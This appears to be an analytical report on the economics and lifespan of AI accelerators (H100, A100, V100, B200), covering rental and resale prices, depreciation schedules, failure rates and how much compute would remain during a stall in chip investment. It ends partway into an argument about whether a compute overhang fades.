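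It was wrong about the Hoppers that customers already owned. In November 2025, Nvidia told investors that cloud companies had sold out and that the installed Blackwell, Hopper and Ampere chips were fully in use, according to a summary of the call by VectorShift. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but CoreWeave's renewed H100 contracts also suggest that older chips were still in demand. The capital charge explains the difference. A buyer can get far more computing for the same money from Blackwell than from a new Hopper, but a Hopper that is already paid for is worth running as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

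Like Nadella, the investment research firm Alpine Macro thinks better software also keeps old chips useful. *What happens to old AI chips* (Ma, 2025) reports the firm's estimate that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at release. The measured gains come mostly while a chip is young. Patel and Nishball found that new software raised the H100's speed in one training test during 2024 by 57% with 16-bit numbers and by 34% with 8-bit numbers. In another test, on a smaller model, the H100's speed improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

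Newer chips then gained more. In tests from October 2025 to early 2026, the B200's output doubled at some speeds, while the H200's output on the same model didn't change because the H200 was already close to its theoretical limit. A program called TileRT later made B200s three times as fast per user as the best earlier 8-bit result, but each group of chips could serve only one request at a time.

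Faster software doesn't necessarily raise an old chip's rent. If every chip's output doubled and the price of a token halved, each chip would earn the same as before. An old chip earns more if its output improves faster than that of other chips, or if cheaper tokens attract enough new demand. Nadella is probably right that software makes old hardware more productive, but recent measurements suggest the software has also widened Blackwell's lead over Hopper.

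Shortages explain more of the strong demand for old chips. Nvidia's list of constraints in November 2025 included memory, chip manufacturing, power and financing, which don't all affect old chips in the same way. When new chips are scarce, customers have to rent old ones, and owners install the few new chips they get in empty space before replacing anything. When power is scarce and new chips are plentiful, owners retire old chips sooner to free up power for new ones. A sudden increase in Rubin supply with no matching growth in data centres could therefore reduce demand for the H100 more than Blackwell's arrival did.

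### Would yearly releases survive a fall in chip sales?

Nvidia could afford to keep designing chips in a slump. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and operating expenses of $9.2 billion, including chip design. If revenue fell by three quarters and the company kept its gross margin of about 75%, its gross profit would be $21.7 billion, more than twice those expenses. With a margin of 50%, gross profit would be $14.5 billion, which would still cover them.

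Purchase commitments could be a bigger problem. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, more than a year of revenue at the current rate. If sales dropped sharply, Nvidia might have to pay for parts for chips it couldn't sell, and it could delay the next generation until it had cleared that stock. Its suppliers would also have less reason to invest in faster memory and new factories.

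On the other hand, Nvidia's main competitor in a slump would be its own installed chips. Customers with full sites and flat budgets would buy a new chip only if it was much better than the ones they had, so Nvidia would have a reason to keep improving its chips. Kerravala points out that Nvidia plans its supply chain years in advance, so Rubin Ultra and Feynman would probably arrive even if a slump began in 2027. The plans for later chips are less certain. Nvidia has not recently had to keep to its yearly schedule through a fall in sales, and it expects no fall soon. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter and growth of 75% in the financial year that ends in January 2028.

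Continued releases would matter to the owners of old chips even if few people bought the new ones at first, because new chips put a ceiling on rents:

highest lasting rent for an old chip = full hourly cost of a new chip ÷ how many times as much work it does

In the example, the ceiling on the old chip's rent is $2.70 ÷ 4, or about $0.68. If rents stayed above this level, somebody would buy new chips and undercut the old ones, provided that chips and power were available. The old chip costs $0.40 to run, so it can still be worth running. But if new chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the ceiling would fall to $0.45 after one year and $0.30 after two. By then, buying and running a new chip would cost less than running the old chips it could replace, and the owner should retire them even with power to spare. If releases stopped, the ceiling would stay at $0.68 and the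 old chip could run until it broke.

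## Market value: what rents and resale prices show

Nvidia's main answer to its critics in 2025 was that old chips move on to easier work. A chip starts out training large models, then goes to inference, and ends up on general scientific and technical computing. Kshirsagar examined this "value cascade" in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a follow-up from December 2025 to his article on competition. He accepts that it could justify a five- or six-year schedule even for chips that spend only a year or two at the frontier, but only under three conditions:

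1. Enough customers want the old chips.
2. New chips don't arrive faster than those customers can take the old ones.
3. Rents stay firm.

Kshirsagar thought all three failed. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data centre products a year, and the market for old chips was a fraction of that size. He compared a better chip to a price cut on new cars. After Tesla cut its prices, used Teslas lost 25 to 30% of their value a year. The rent for an H100 had fallen from over $8 an hour to about $2.50. Silicon Data, a company that tracks chip prices, put the rent at $2.10 on 17 December 2025, and at $1.35 for the A100. Kshirsagar concluded that rents covered running costs and little else.

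That was too pessimistic even at the time. Patel and Nishball's estimated cost of $1.42 an hour for an H100 includes the purchase price, so an owner with those costs still made a profit renting it out at $2.10.

### H100 rents since 2023

Prices also fell less for most customers than the drop from $8 to $2.50 suggests. A customer can rent a chip by the hour, on demand, or sign a contract for months or years at a lower price. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), most of the market consists of privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Providers that rent by the hour often keep the same posted price for months, even when they have no chips left to rent.

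SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives both kinds of price. The one-year figures below are midpoints of the range covering the middle half of the market. The composite index also includes posted prices and gives hyperscalers extra weight.

| Period | H100, one-year contract | H100, composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
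| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – |

Contract rents fell by 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, then rose by 38% in five months. The composite index showed none of this recovery.

SemiAnalysis attributed the recovery partly to a jump in demand, above all from AI agents and from image and video generation. It also pointed to memory, which became so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned plans to buy new servers. By March it was hard to find even 64 H100s to rent. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, which fits what CoreWeave had said about its own renewals.

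### Rents in late 2026

H100 rents kept rising in the summer. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported an increase from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, based on data from Ornn, a marketplace for computing power. In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The latest figure, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), is $2.95 on 28 November. The choice of index can therefore matter more than several months of price changes, but rents clearly rose over the year. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in twelve months, while Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October.

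The rental market for newer chips weakened in November. SpaceX, which rents out large AI data centres, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, so SpaceX offered them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate of $6.53.

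A few days later, The Information reported that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40% within weeks. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) summarises the reasons: new export controls had left extra chips in the United States, and higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres had reduced AI companies' demand. Burry commented that if the report was right, the decline had only just begun. Responding to the news about SpaceX, Elon Musk said rents were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 GPUs but rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out GPUs, so Musk has reason to stress the increases.

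These cuts followed a steep rise. Ornn's figures put B200 rents at $6.75 an hour in early September and $9.07 in late November, when they had already fallen 8.8% from their peak. The $5 that SpaceX wants for its H200s is more than the $4.56 they fetched in September. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported on 4 December that, according to Silicon Data, B200 rents in November were 28% above their May level without a contract, 22% above it on one-year contracts and 14% above it on two-year contracts. Rents rose less on longer contracts, which suggests that customers expected part of the increase to be temporary.

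### Kshirsagar's conditions a year later

Demand for old chips was far stronger in 2026 than Kshirsagar expected, but few passed down to smaller customers. SemiAnalysis found that the big AI developers were renewing their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters. That kept the chips off the market, so smaller companies never had to absorb them. Anthropic's H200s are the first large test of whether smaller companies can. At $5 an hour per chip, renting those H200s would cost about $2.2 billion a year.

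Ma reports that Alpine Macro saw another group of customers in China, which it thought would take almost any AI chips it could get, through the black market if necessary. The export controls of late 2026 have worked against such sales, leaving more chips in the American market just as Anthropic gives some back.

The second condition, no flood of new chips, held for most of the year even though supply grew enormously. Nvidia's revenue reached $115 billion in a single quarter, the same amount Kshirsagar had cited for a whole year of data centre sales. Yet in the spring, customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. It is uncertain whether the condition still holds in December, because SpaceX plans to install many next-generation chips in 2027.

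The third condition clearly held for the H100. Kshirsagar's forecast was wrong for 2026, but his reasoning about a glut remains untested because no real glut has occurred yet.

### Old A100s

The A100 is a better test of long life because it is two years older than the H100. On 8 October 2026, the rental company Massed Compute listed the A100 at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour and the H100 at $2.73 (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*). The A100 has about a third of the H100's computing power, so its customers pay roughly 50% more per unit of computing. Some probably have work too small to fill an H100, or software they would rather not move to another chip.

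CoreWeave's A100 contract into 2029 is stronger evidence than a list price, because a customer has committed to pay for years. However, CoreWeave hasn't published the rate, and it's hard to tell from one contract how many other A100s could be rented out for as long. Amazon says it hasn't retired any of its A100 servers. This covers a whole fleet, but a server can be worth keeping on even if it earns only slightly more than it costs to run.

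### Resale prices

Second-hand prices look much worse than rents. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built DumpsterCluster, a cluster of 128 used V100s, and collected prices for used chips up to March 2026.

| Chip | Price when new | Used price, March 2026 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB of memory | $10,000 (2018) | $60 | 99.4% |
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 (2020) | $1,900 | 84.2% |
| H100, 80 GB | about $32,000 (2024) | $18,500 | 42% |

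Luria warned that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three or four years. The A100 took almost six years to lose that much, and the H100 had lost less than half after about three and a half. After almost six years, an A100 bought at its release and depreciated over six years, as in the companies' accounts, would have had about 3% of its cost left on the books but would have sold for 16%.

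The team fitted a curve to the V100 and A100 prices:

price after *t* months = launch price × exp(−(*t* ÷ *τ*)^*β*)

Here *τ* sets how long the decline takes, and a *β* above 1 means that the percentage lost each month grows with age. The fitted *β* is 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, which implies that prices fall slowly at first and then steeply. The curve deserves caution because it has no data from the first three years, when few of these chips were for sale. It also gives about $715 for a V100 in May 2024, when the team bought theirs in bulk for $215 each.

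Memory explains part of the difference between chips. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory sold for $5,800, three times as much as one with 40. The V100s in the cluster have only 16. When Cao and colleagues ran a small language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on them, each V100 produced about 1/17 as much text as an H100. With a 70-billion-parameter model, which they had to spread over many chips, each V100 produced about 1/210 as much.

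The costs differed just as much. V100s were the cheapest way to run the small model, counting the chips' second-hand price and electricity at American prices. For the large model, a V100's electricity alone cost about 20 cents per million tokens, while a used H100 cost 9 cents in total if it lasted three years. Old chips can therefore move to lighter work, as Nvidia said, but that doesn't help an owner whose customers all want large models.

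The V100s held up well physically. In a year of continuous use, only one of the 128 needed replacing.

### Why a cheap chip can still earn rent

A buyer pays for what a chip will earn in future, after costs:

resale price = future rent − future running costs − cost of putting the chip into service

with the future amounts discounted to today. The current owner has already put the chip into service and often has a customer for it, so the chip is worth more to the owner than to a buyer.

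If an 80-gigabyte A100 rents for $1.35 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, an owner who rents it out all year earns about $8,300 after running costs, more than the $5,800 the chip would sell for. A buyer who keeps it running all year but rents it out only half the time earns $2,400. The buyer must also pay for a server, a network and data-centre space out of that.

Most of the rent for a V100 goes to electricity. The lowest price on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in September 2026 was 5.3 cents an hour, or $464 a year if the chip is rented continuously. That is nearly eight times the chip's $60 purchase price. But if the chip and its share of the server draw 0.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs 4 cents an hour, which leaves about $114 a year. In DumpsterCluster, the used servers and network equipment cost another $112 per chip. A price of $60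 is therefore quite reasonable, even though the chip still works and has customers.

### One H100 bought in 2023

Suppose a company buys an H100 in April 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. It rents the chip out on a new one-year contract every April, at the midpoint rents in the SemiAnalysis data, and pays $0.50 an hour to run it. The table compares the cash from the chip with two six-year depreciation schedules, straight-line and sum-of-years-digits, which puts more of the depreciation in the early years. Amounts are rounded to the nearest $100.

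| Year from April | Rent per hour | Cash after running costs | Straight-line charge | Profit | Front-loaded charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.05 | $22,300 | $6,700 | $15,700 | $11,400 | $10,900 |
| 2024 | $2.35 | $16,200 | $6,700 | $9,500 | $9,500 | $6,700 |
| 2025 | $1.95 | $12,700 | $6,700 | $6,000 | $7,600 | $5,100 |
| 2026 | $2.40 | $16,600 | $6,700 | $10,000 | $5,700 | $10,900 |

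The chip earns back its price about six weeks into the third year. Even if the company wants a 10% yearly return, three years are enough to earn back the price and that return.

Up to 2025, the front-loaded schedule fits the chip's income better. Cash income fell by 43% between the first year and the third, while the front-loaded charge fell by a third and the straight-line charge stayed the same. Zeoli and MBI Deep Dives expected this pattern. The shortage then raised income in the fourth year above its second-year level, which neither schedule allows for. On a three-year schedule, the company would have reported a small loss in the third year and then a $16,600 profit once the chip's book value had reached zero.

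The chip would have stayed profitable without the recovery. At the October 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, it would still have brought in $10,500 a year after running costs, more than either charge for the fourth year. A company that bought an H100 when rents were that low faced a much poorer outlook. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* estimates that a newly bought H100 loses money over five years if it rents for less than $1.65 an hour, and returns barely 10% a year at $2.85, even with every hour rented.

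The example also casts doubt on Brightman's figure of $36,000 for an H100's profit in its second year. With these running costs and his apparent depreciation charge, the chip would have had to earn about $5.40 an hour all year to make that much. The composite index was near that level in early 2024, but customers on one-year contracts were paying less than $3. He may have used posted prices.

### Better chips or less scarcity?

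An old chip's rent can fall because newer chips do the work more cheaply, or because chips of every kind have become easier to get. Comparing it with the rent of a newer chip helps to separate the two:

H100 rent = B200 rent × (H100 rent ÷ B200 rent)

Over a few months, the B200's rent mostly follows scarcity, while the ratio measures how far the H100 has fallen behind.

| | 7 September 2026 | 28 November 2026 | Change |
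|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% |
| H100 ÷ B200 | 0.49 | 0.31 | −36% |

The November figures may come from a different index, though the B200 figure is close to Ornn's for the same week. On these numbers, the H100 lost more than a third of its value relative to the B200 in twelve weeks, and growing scarcity hid most of the loss. If the ratio had stayed at 0.49, an H100 would have rented for about $4.60.

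Speed can't be the whole reason, because the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more memory, and the gap between their rents still grew from 39% to 133%. Customers seem to have wanted the extra memory. That would fit the growth of AI agents, whose long tasks need a lot of it. If so, an H100 could become obsolete for the best-paid work while its processor is still fast enough.

Most of the earlier fall in rents must have come from the end of the first H100 shortage rather than from better chips. Rents on one-year contracts fell by 23% between early 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, when Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar was improving by only 6% a year. From October 2025 to March 2026, scarcity and better chips had opposite effects on rents. H100 rents rose by almost 40%, even though SemiAnalysis estimated that Blackwell chips could produce 30 times as many tokens per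 second as Hoppers had a year before.

### Why these prices may not last through a stall

If new chips were easy to buy, competition from them would hold old chips' rents far below current prices. An H100 has a full cost of $1.42 an hour, and a GB200 provides 1.8 times as much computing per dollar, so an H100's rent should then settle at about $0.79 an hour. The rent in November was $2.95, nearly four times that, and the difference depends on customers being unable to get enough new chips.

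A stall could end the shortage, because chips already on order would keep arriving while demand levelled off. H100s would then compete with Blackwell chips whose owners had already paid for them and would rent them out at any price above running costs. Suppose an H100 costs $0.50 an hour to run, and a B200 costs $0.80 but does 2.5 times the work. The B200's owner could profitably charge anything over $0.32 for the work an H100 does in an hour, so H100s would have customers only if the B200s were fully booked.

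Resale prices could fall even further. A buyer of used chips needs power, cooling, a network and skilled staff, and Princeton CITP points out that the companies that have all of these are largely the ones that would be selling. A used H100 sold for $18,500 in March 2026, when there were few sellers and almost nothing to rent. A lender can infer very little from that price about what 50,000 of them would sell for in a slump.

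But the effect on rents depends on what causes the stall. 星島日報 mentions tight credit as one explanation for the H100's rise in 2026, because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones. A financial stall could therefore support rents for old chips as long as customers could still pay. If governments instead limited the size of training runs while demand for inference kept growing, H100 rents might hardly fall at all.

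## How much usable compute would survive a stall

A slump could cut an H100's resale price to almost nothing, but the chip would still do as many operations per second as before. The computing power left after a stall depends on how many chips are in place when it starts, how fast those chips fail or their owners retire them, and how many new ones keep arriving.

### The compute stock

The compute stock is all the accelerators installed and working at a given time, measured in H100-equivalents. In principle it is a simple sum:

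compute stock = sum over past years of (H100-equivalents shipped × share still in service)

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they ship, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it divides the revenue from each type of chip by an average price. It estimated 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Huang disclosed, and 4.3 million Hoppers, slightly more than the 4 million he disclosed. Amazon's chips are the hardest to count because most of the evidence on them is indirect.

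Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. New capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 2023, when the H100 arrived, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin.

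At 2.5 times a year, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Half of that computing power would be less than about nine months old:

median age = ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 = 0.76 years

By then, chipmakers would be shipping at a rate of about 46 million H100-equivalents a year, equal to 92% of all they had shipped until then. The three cases below start from this position.

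Some of the chips in the total aren't running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If shipments had stopped that day, the number of working chips, in H100-equivalents, would still have grown by 25% to 67% as owners installed the rest, provided they could get the power.

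### An early attempt to subtract failures

In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the installed stock of Nvidia chips at about 4 million H100-equivalents after subtracting failed GPUs. It assumed that GPUs last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. Shortening the average to three years cut the total by roughly a quarter, to about 3 million, while lengthening it to nine years left the total at about 4 million.

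Epoch AI took its range from two sets of failure data. Titan's GPUs averaged 2.9 years between failures, and the H100s in the Llama 3 run averaged about nine years. Epoch acknowledged that many of these failures weren't permanent, so both figures are lower bounds on a GPU's life. Delta's replacement rates of under 1% a year suggest that true losses by early 2025 were much smaller than the pessimistic estimate of a quarter.

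The same data show how a chip generation can become unimportant without disappearing. At the end of 2022, Ampere chips provided 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's data centre GPUs. Two years later, their total computing power had risen by about a tenth, but their share had fallen to 21% because buyers had added so many Hopper chips.

The newer totals from Epoch AI don't subtract retired chips, so a forecast for a stall has to estimate those losses separately.

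### If shipments stop

In the harshest case, no new accelerators arrive. This is unlikely, but TSMC makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a war or blockade could cut off almost all new supply.

If a constant share of chips fails each year and owners keep the rest, the share of the stock that remains is exp(−rate × years), the survival formula given earlier.

Owners might also retire every chip at a fixed age. Most of the stock is very new, so few chips would reach that age at first and most would reach it close together. With a retirement age of *L* years and past growth of 2.5 times a year, the share left after *t* years is:

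share left = (1 − 2.5^(*t* − *L*)) ÷ (1 − 2.5^(−*L*))

| Years without shipments | 1% fail each year | 9% fail each year | Owners retire chips at six years | Owners retire chips at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 98% | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 76% | 94% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | 70% | 84% | 0% |
| 5 | 95% | 64% | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 94% | 58% | 0% | 0% |

The 9% rate is very pessimistic, because it counts every interruption from a faulty GPU or GPU memory in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip. Even so, it leaves three-quarters of the stock after three years. A defect like Titan's would also leave about 75% after three years, and 41% after six, if every accelerator failed at 0.3% a year until it was two and a half years old and at 20% a year after that.

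The last two columns make little sense in this case, because owners would have little reason to retire working chips that faced no competition from new ones. They might do so if demand collapsed, but even then they could store the chips for later.

The chips awaiting installation would also offset some of the failures. If they added 25% to the working stock, it would take about two and a half years for the stock to fall back to its earlier size at a failure rate of 9% a year, and 22 years at 1%.

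### If shipments stay flat

A stall in the largest training runs wouldn't necessarily reduce chip sales, because companies might still want more chips for inference. Suppose chipmakers keep shipping 46 million H100-equivalents a year and every chip stays in service for exactly *L* years. After *L* years, the stock consists of *L* years of shipments and stops growing. Its final size relative to the start is:

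final stock ÷ starting stock = *L* × ln 2.5 ÷ (1 − 2.5^(−*L*))

This is 6 × 0.916 ÷ 0.996 = 5.5 for six-year lives and 3 × 0.916 ÷ 0.936 = 2.9 for three-year lives. Epoch AI thinks a typical Nvidia chip's life is likely three to six years.

| Years of flat shipments | Stock with six-year lives (start = 1) | Stock with three-year lives (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
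| 3 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The chips' lifetime makes little difference for the first two years, because few of them are old enough to retire. The stock grows so much because yearly shipments at the start are nearly as large as the whole stock. If shipments had only doubled each year before the stall, the stock would grow to 4.2 times its starting size with six-year lives and 2.4 times with three-year lives.

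Flat spending differs from flat shipments because a dollar buys more computing power each year. Epoch AI expects the stock to keep growing for years even if spending stays flat. If performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, and chips lasted six years, six years of flat spending would multiply the stock by about 13. At the 49% annual improvement seen from 2023 to 2025, the stock would grow about 23-fold.

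A shortage of electricity would probably prevent that, and might prevent flat shipments too. A B200 draws 1,200 watts and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A yearly supply of 46 million H100-equivalents would therefore need about 44 gigawatts of new capacity if the chips were all B200s, or about 24 gigawatts at Rubin's efficiency. The largest known AI data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts. Owners who run out of power have to retire old chips to make room for new ones, so chips would have shorter lives just as the stock became large.

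### How many chips it takes to keep the stock constant

Shipments could fall a long way before the stock began to shrink. If flat shipments eventually multiply the stock by 5.5, then 1 ÷ 5.5 of those shipments, or 18%, is enough to keep it at its starting size. With three-year lives the figure is 1 ÷ 2.9, or 34%:

share of current shipments needed = (1 − 2.5^(−*L*)) ÷ (*L* × ln 2.5)

These are averages over the life of a chip. With six-year lives, retirements in the first months of the stall would be only 0.4% of the shipment rate at its start. They would rise to 100% of that rate just before the end of the sixth year, when the last chips of the boom would be retiring. If the industry bought chips at a steady 18% of that starting rate, its stock would rise by about half over four years and then fall back. Real chips don't all retire at the same age, so the drop would be less sudden.

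If owners replaced only broken chips, they would need even fewer. A 1% replacement rate would require about 1% of current shipments, and a 9% rate would require about 9%.

If chip shipments fell by three-quarters and stayed there, the stock would eventually grow to 1.4 times its starting size if chips lasted six years, but shrink to 0.7 times if they lasted three. The disputed lifetime matters most when sales fall steeply but don't stop, because the stock grows with either lifetime if sales hold up, and owners have much less reason to retire chips early if sales stop entirely.

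Brightman (2026) estimates that more than half of the hyperscalers' projected spending for 2026 replaces obsolete hardware, but very little of that spending can be needed to replace lost computing power. If chips last three years and shipments grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, the chips retired in 2026 date from 2023, when shipments were about a sixteenth as large. Replacing their computing power would take about 6% of current shipments.

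### What the frontier life study measured

The count so far treats every H100-equivalent in the stock equally, whatever its age, but developers stop using old chips for their largest models. The March 2025 study in which Epoch AI put the typical frontier life at just under four years also covered older chips and a wider group of notable models.

| Chips | Designs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
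| V100 and later, ten largest models | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Before the V100, ten largest models | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| V100 and later, all notable models | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 years |

The median comes from only five designs, so one more model trained on an old chip could shift it. Epoch AI couldn't identify the hardware behind 24 of the 88 largest models, though it worked out that 15 of those wouldn't affect the results. Its seven-month rule also left out designs that developers were still using for such models. Some of those may end up with the longest frontier lives, so excluding them probably lowers the median. But developers usually publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the measured lives slightly too long.

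The shorter median for all notable models is misleading because, as Epoch AI explains, this group includes less popular chips, which tend to drop out of use quickly. The longest life in the group is 6.5 years, so somebody trained a notable model on a chip about two years past the longest frontier life in the study.

These lifetimes describe what developers chose to do while training runs were growing very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 530-fold over 3.9 years. A developer who kept using the same type of chip would have needed hundreds of times as many chips, or a much longer run, to stay among the ten largest training runs, so buying newer chips was easier.

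In a stall, the largest runs would stop growing, so a chip good enough for them at the start would still be good enough years later. Developers might still prefer newer chips to save power or time. But the main reason old chips fell out of the top ten would be gone, so the median of 3.9 years would be a poor forecast of how long old chips could train large models.

### One large training run on old chips

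How inconvenient would the old chips be? Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, is the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The number of chips needed for a run of that size is:

chips = total operations ÷ (running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation)

Suppose the run takes 100 days, the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. For 16-bit arithmetic, Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion operations per second, the A100 at 312 trillion and the H100 at 989 trillion. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. The power figures below are based on the chips' maximum draw, doubled to cover the rest of the data centre.

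| | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 1,160,000 | 464,000 | 146,000 | 58,000 |
| Power | 690 MW | 370 MW | 205 MW | 140 MW |
| Electricity for 100 days | $167 million | $89 million | $49 million | $33 million |
| Average time between interruptions | 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 34 minutes | 87 minutes |

The last row assumes that every type of chip causes 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, the rate in the 32,000-GPU job described earlier.

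For the V100, the run is close to impossible. Epoch AI's early-2025 data imply that only about 650,000 V100s were still working at the end of 2024, and the run would have taken all of them about 180 days. The table's assumption that a V100 is about an eighth as useful as an H100 is also generous, since Cao and colleagues measured only 1/210 when running a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a large model on V100s would mean splitting it into many small pieces and spending much of the time passing data between them. If utilisation fell to 20%, the run would need 2.3 million V100s.

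The A100 is slow and awkward but usable. The run would take about 18% of the A100s and other Ampere chips that Epoch AI estimated were in service at the end of 2024. These chips would use $56 million more electricity than B200s, but 58,000 new B200s would cost about $2.1 billion at Epoch AI's price of $37,000 each. If someone already owned enough A100s and had no better use for them, saving on electricity wouldn't be a good reason to buy new chips.

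Owners of A100s can currently earn more by renting them to smaller customers, who pay more for an A100 relative to its speed than for an H100. At autumn 2026 rents, 464,000 A100s would cost about $1.5 billion for 100 days, while 146,000 H100s would cost about $1.0 billion. Developers therefore have a financial reason to leave A100s to others, but that reason could disappear in a slump.

Networking is a bigger obstacle than electricity. A run across 464,000 A100s needs more than three times as many connections as one on H100s. If each interruption stopped the whole job, one every 11 minutes would leave little time for useful work, so developers would have to keep most of the chips running while a few recovered. Few owners are likely to have that many A100s in one place, since even the largest AI data centre had a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch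 AI. Moving the chips together or training across several sites would take time and money.

These problems affect the H100 less. The largest known site, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the run in about three weeks.

A run of this size would need about 0.3% of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, and one ten times as large would need 3%. Even with a 9% replacement rate and no new chips for six years, more than enough compute would remain for a run that was large at the start of the stall. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a million H100-equivalents could handle dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. The size of the surviving stock matters more for how many experiments developers could run, how many copies of a model they could operate, and how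 much larger the next run could be.

Inference is easier for old chips. Analysts at Alpine Macro, quoted by Fortune (2025), argued that for inference "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality". That holds if the model fits comfortably in the chips' memory. If it doesn't, as in the V100 test, the work takes many more chips than one would estimate from their peak speed.

### The half-life of seven quarters

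A much gloomier figure comes from *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026), which models an economy with both AI capacity and conventional capital, such as buildings and machinery. After a disturbance, AI capacity returns to its long-run level with a half-life of about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

If depreciation alone caused this, AI capacity would lose about 9% a quarter, or 33% a year:

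share left = 0.5^(quarters ÷ 7)

After three years without investment, 30% of the usable compute would be left, compared with 97% at a 1% replacement rate. But the half-life in the model describes a return to normal, which also depends on how much people invest during that time, so it isn't a measured chip lifetime.

The loss in Rice's model is economic obsolescence, which can happen to chips that still work. If new chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, the cost of buying the same computing power halves in 1.74 years, or almost exactly seven quarters. An H100 would lose half its replacement value in that time but still run as fast as before. The match with the seven-quarter half-life may be a coincidence, but it shows that such a half-life can be realistic for the value of AI hardware and still be far too short for its computing power. Subtracting this loss from a stock measured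 in H100-equivalents would be a mistake, because that unit already gives older chips less weight for being slower.

In Rice's model, if hardware is short-lived, modest changes in total spending can cause large swings in measured AI investment while the stock of hardware changes much less. A collapse in chip orders could therefore be widely reported long before the world had noticeably less computing power.

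## Does a compute overhang fade during a stall?

If AI chips lose their value as quickly as Burry and Kshirsagar believe, a compute overhang might disappear on its own during a long stall. Developers would then have little spare computing power when they started again, and progress would resume at an ordinary pace. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI chips lose most of their value within about three years.
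2. Owners scrap chips that have lost their value, or can't use them.
3. Nobody replaces those chips during a stall.
4. The overhang consists of those chips.
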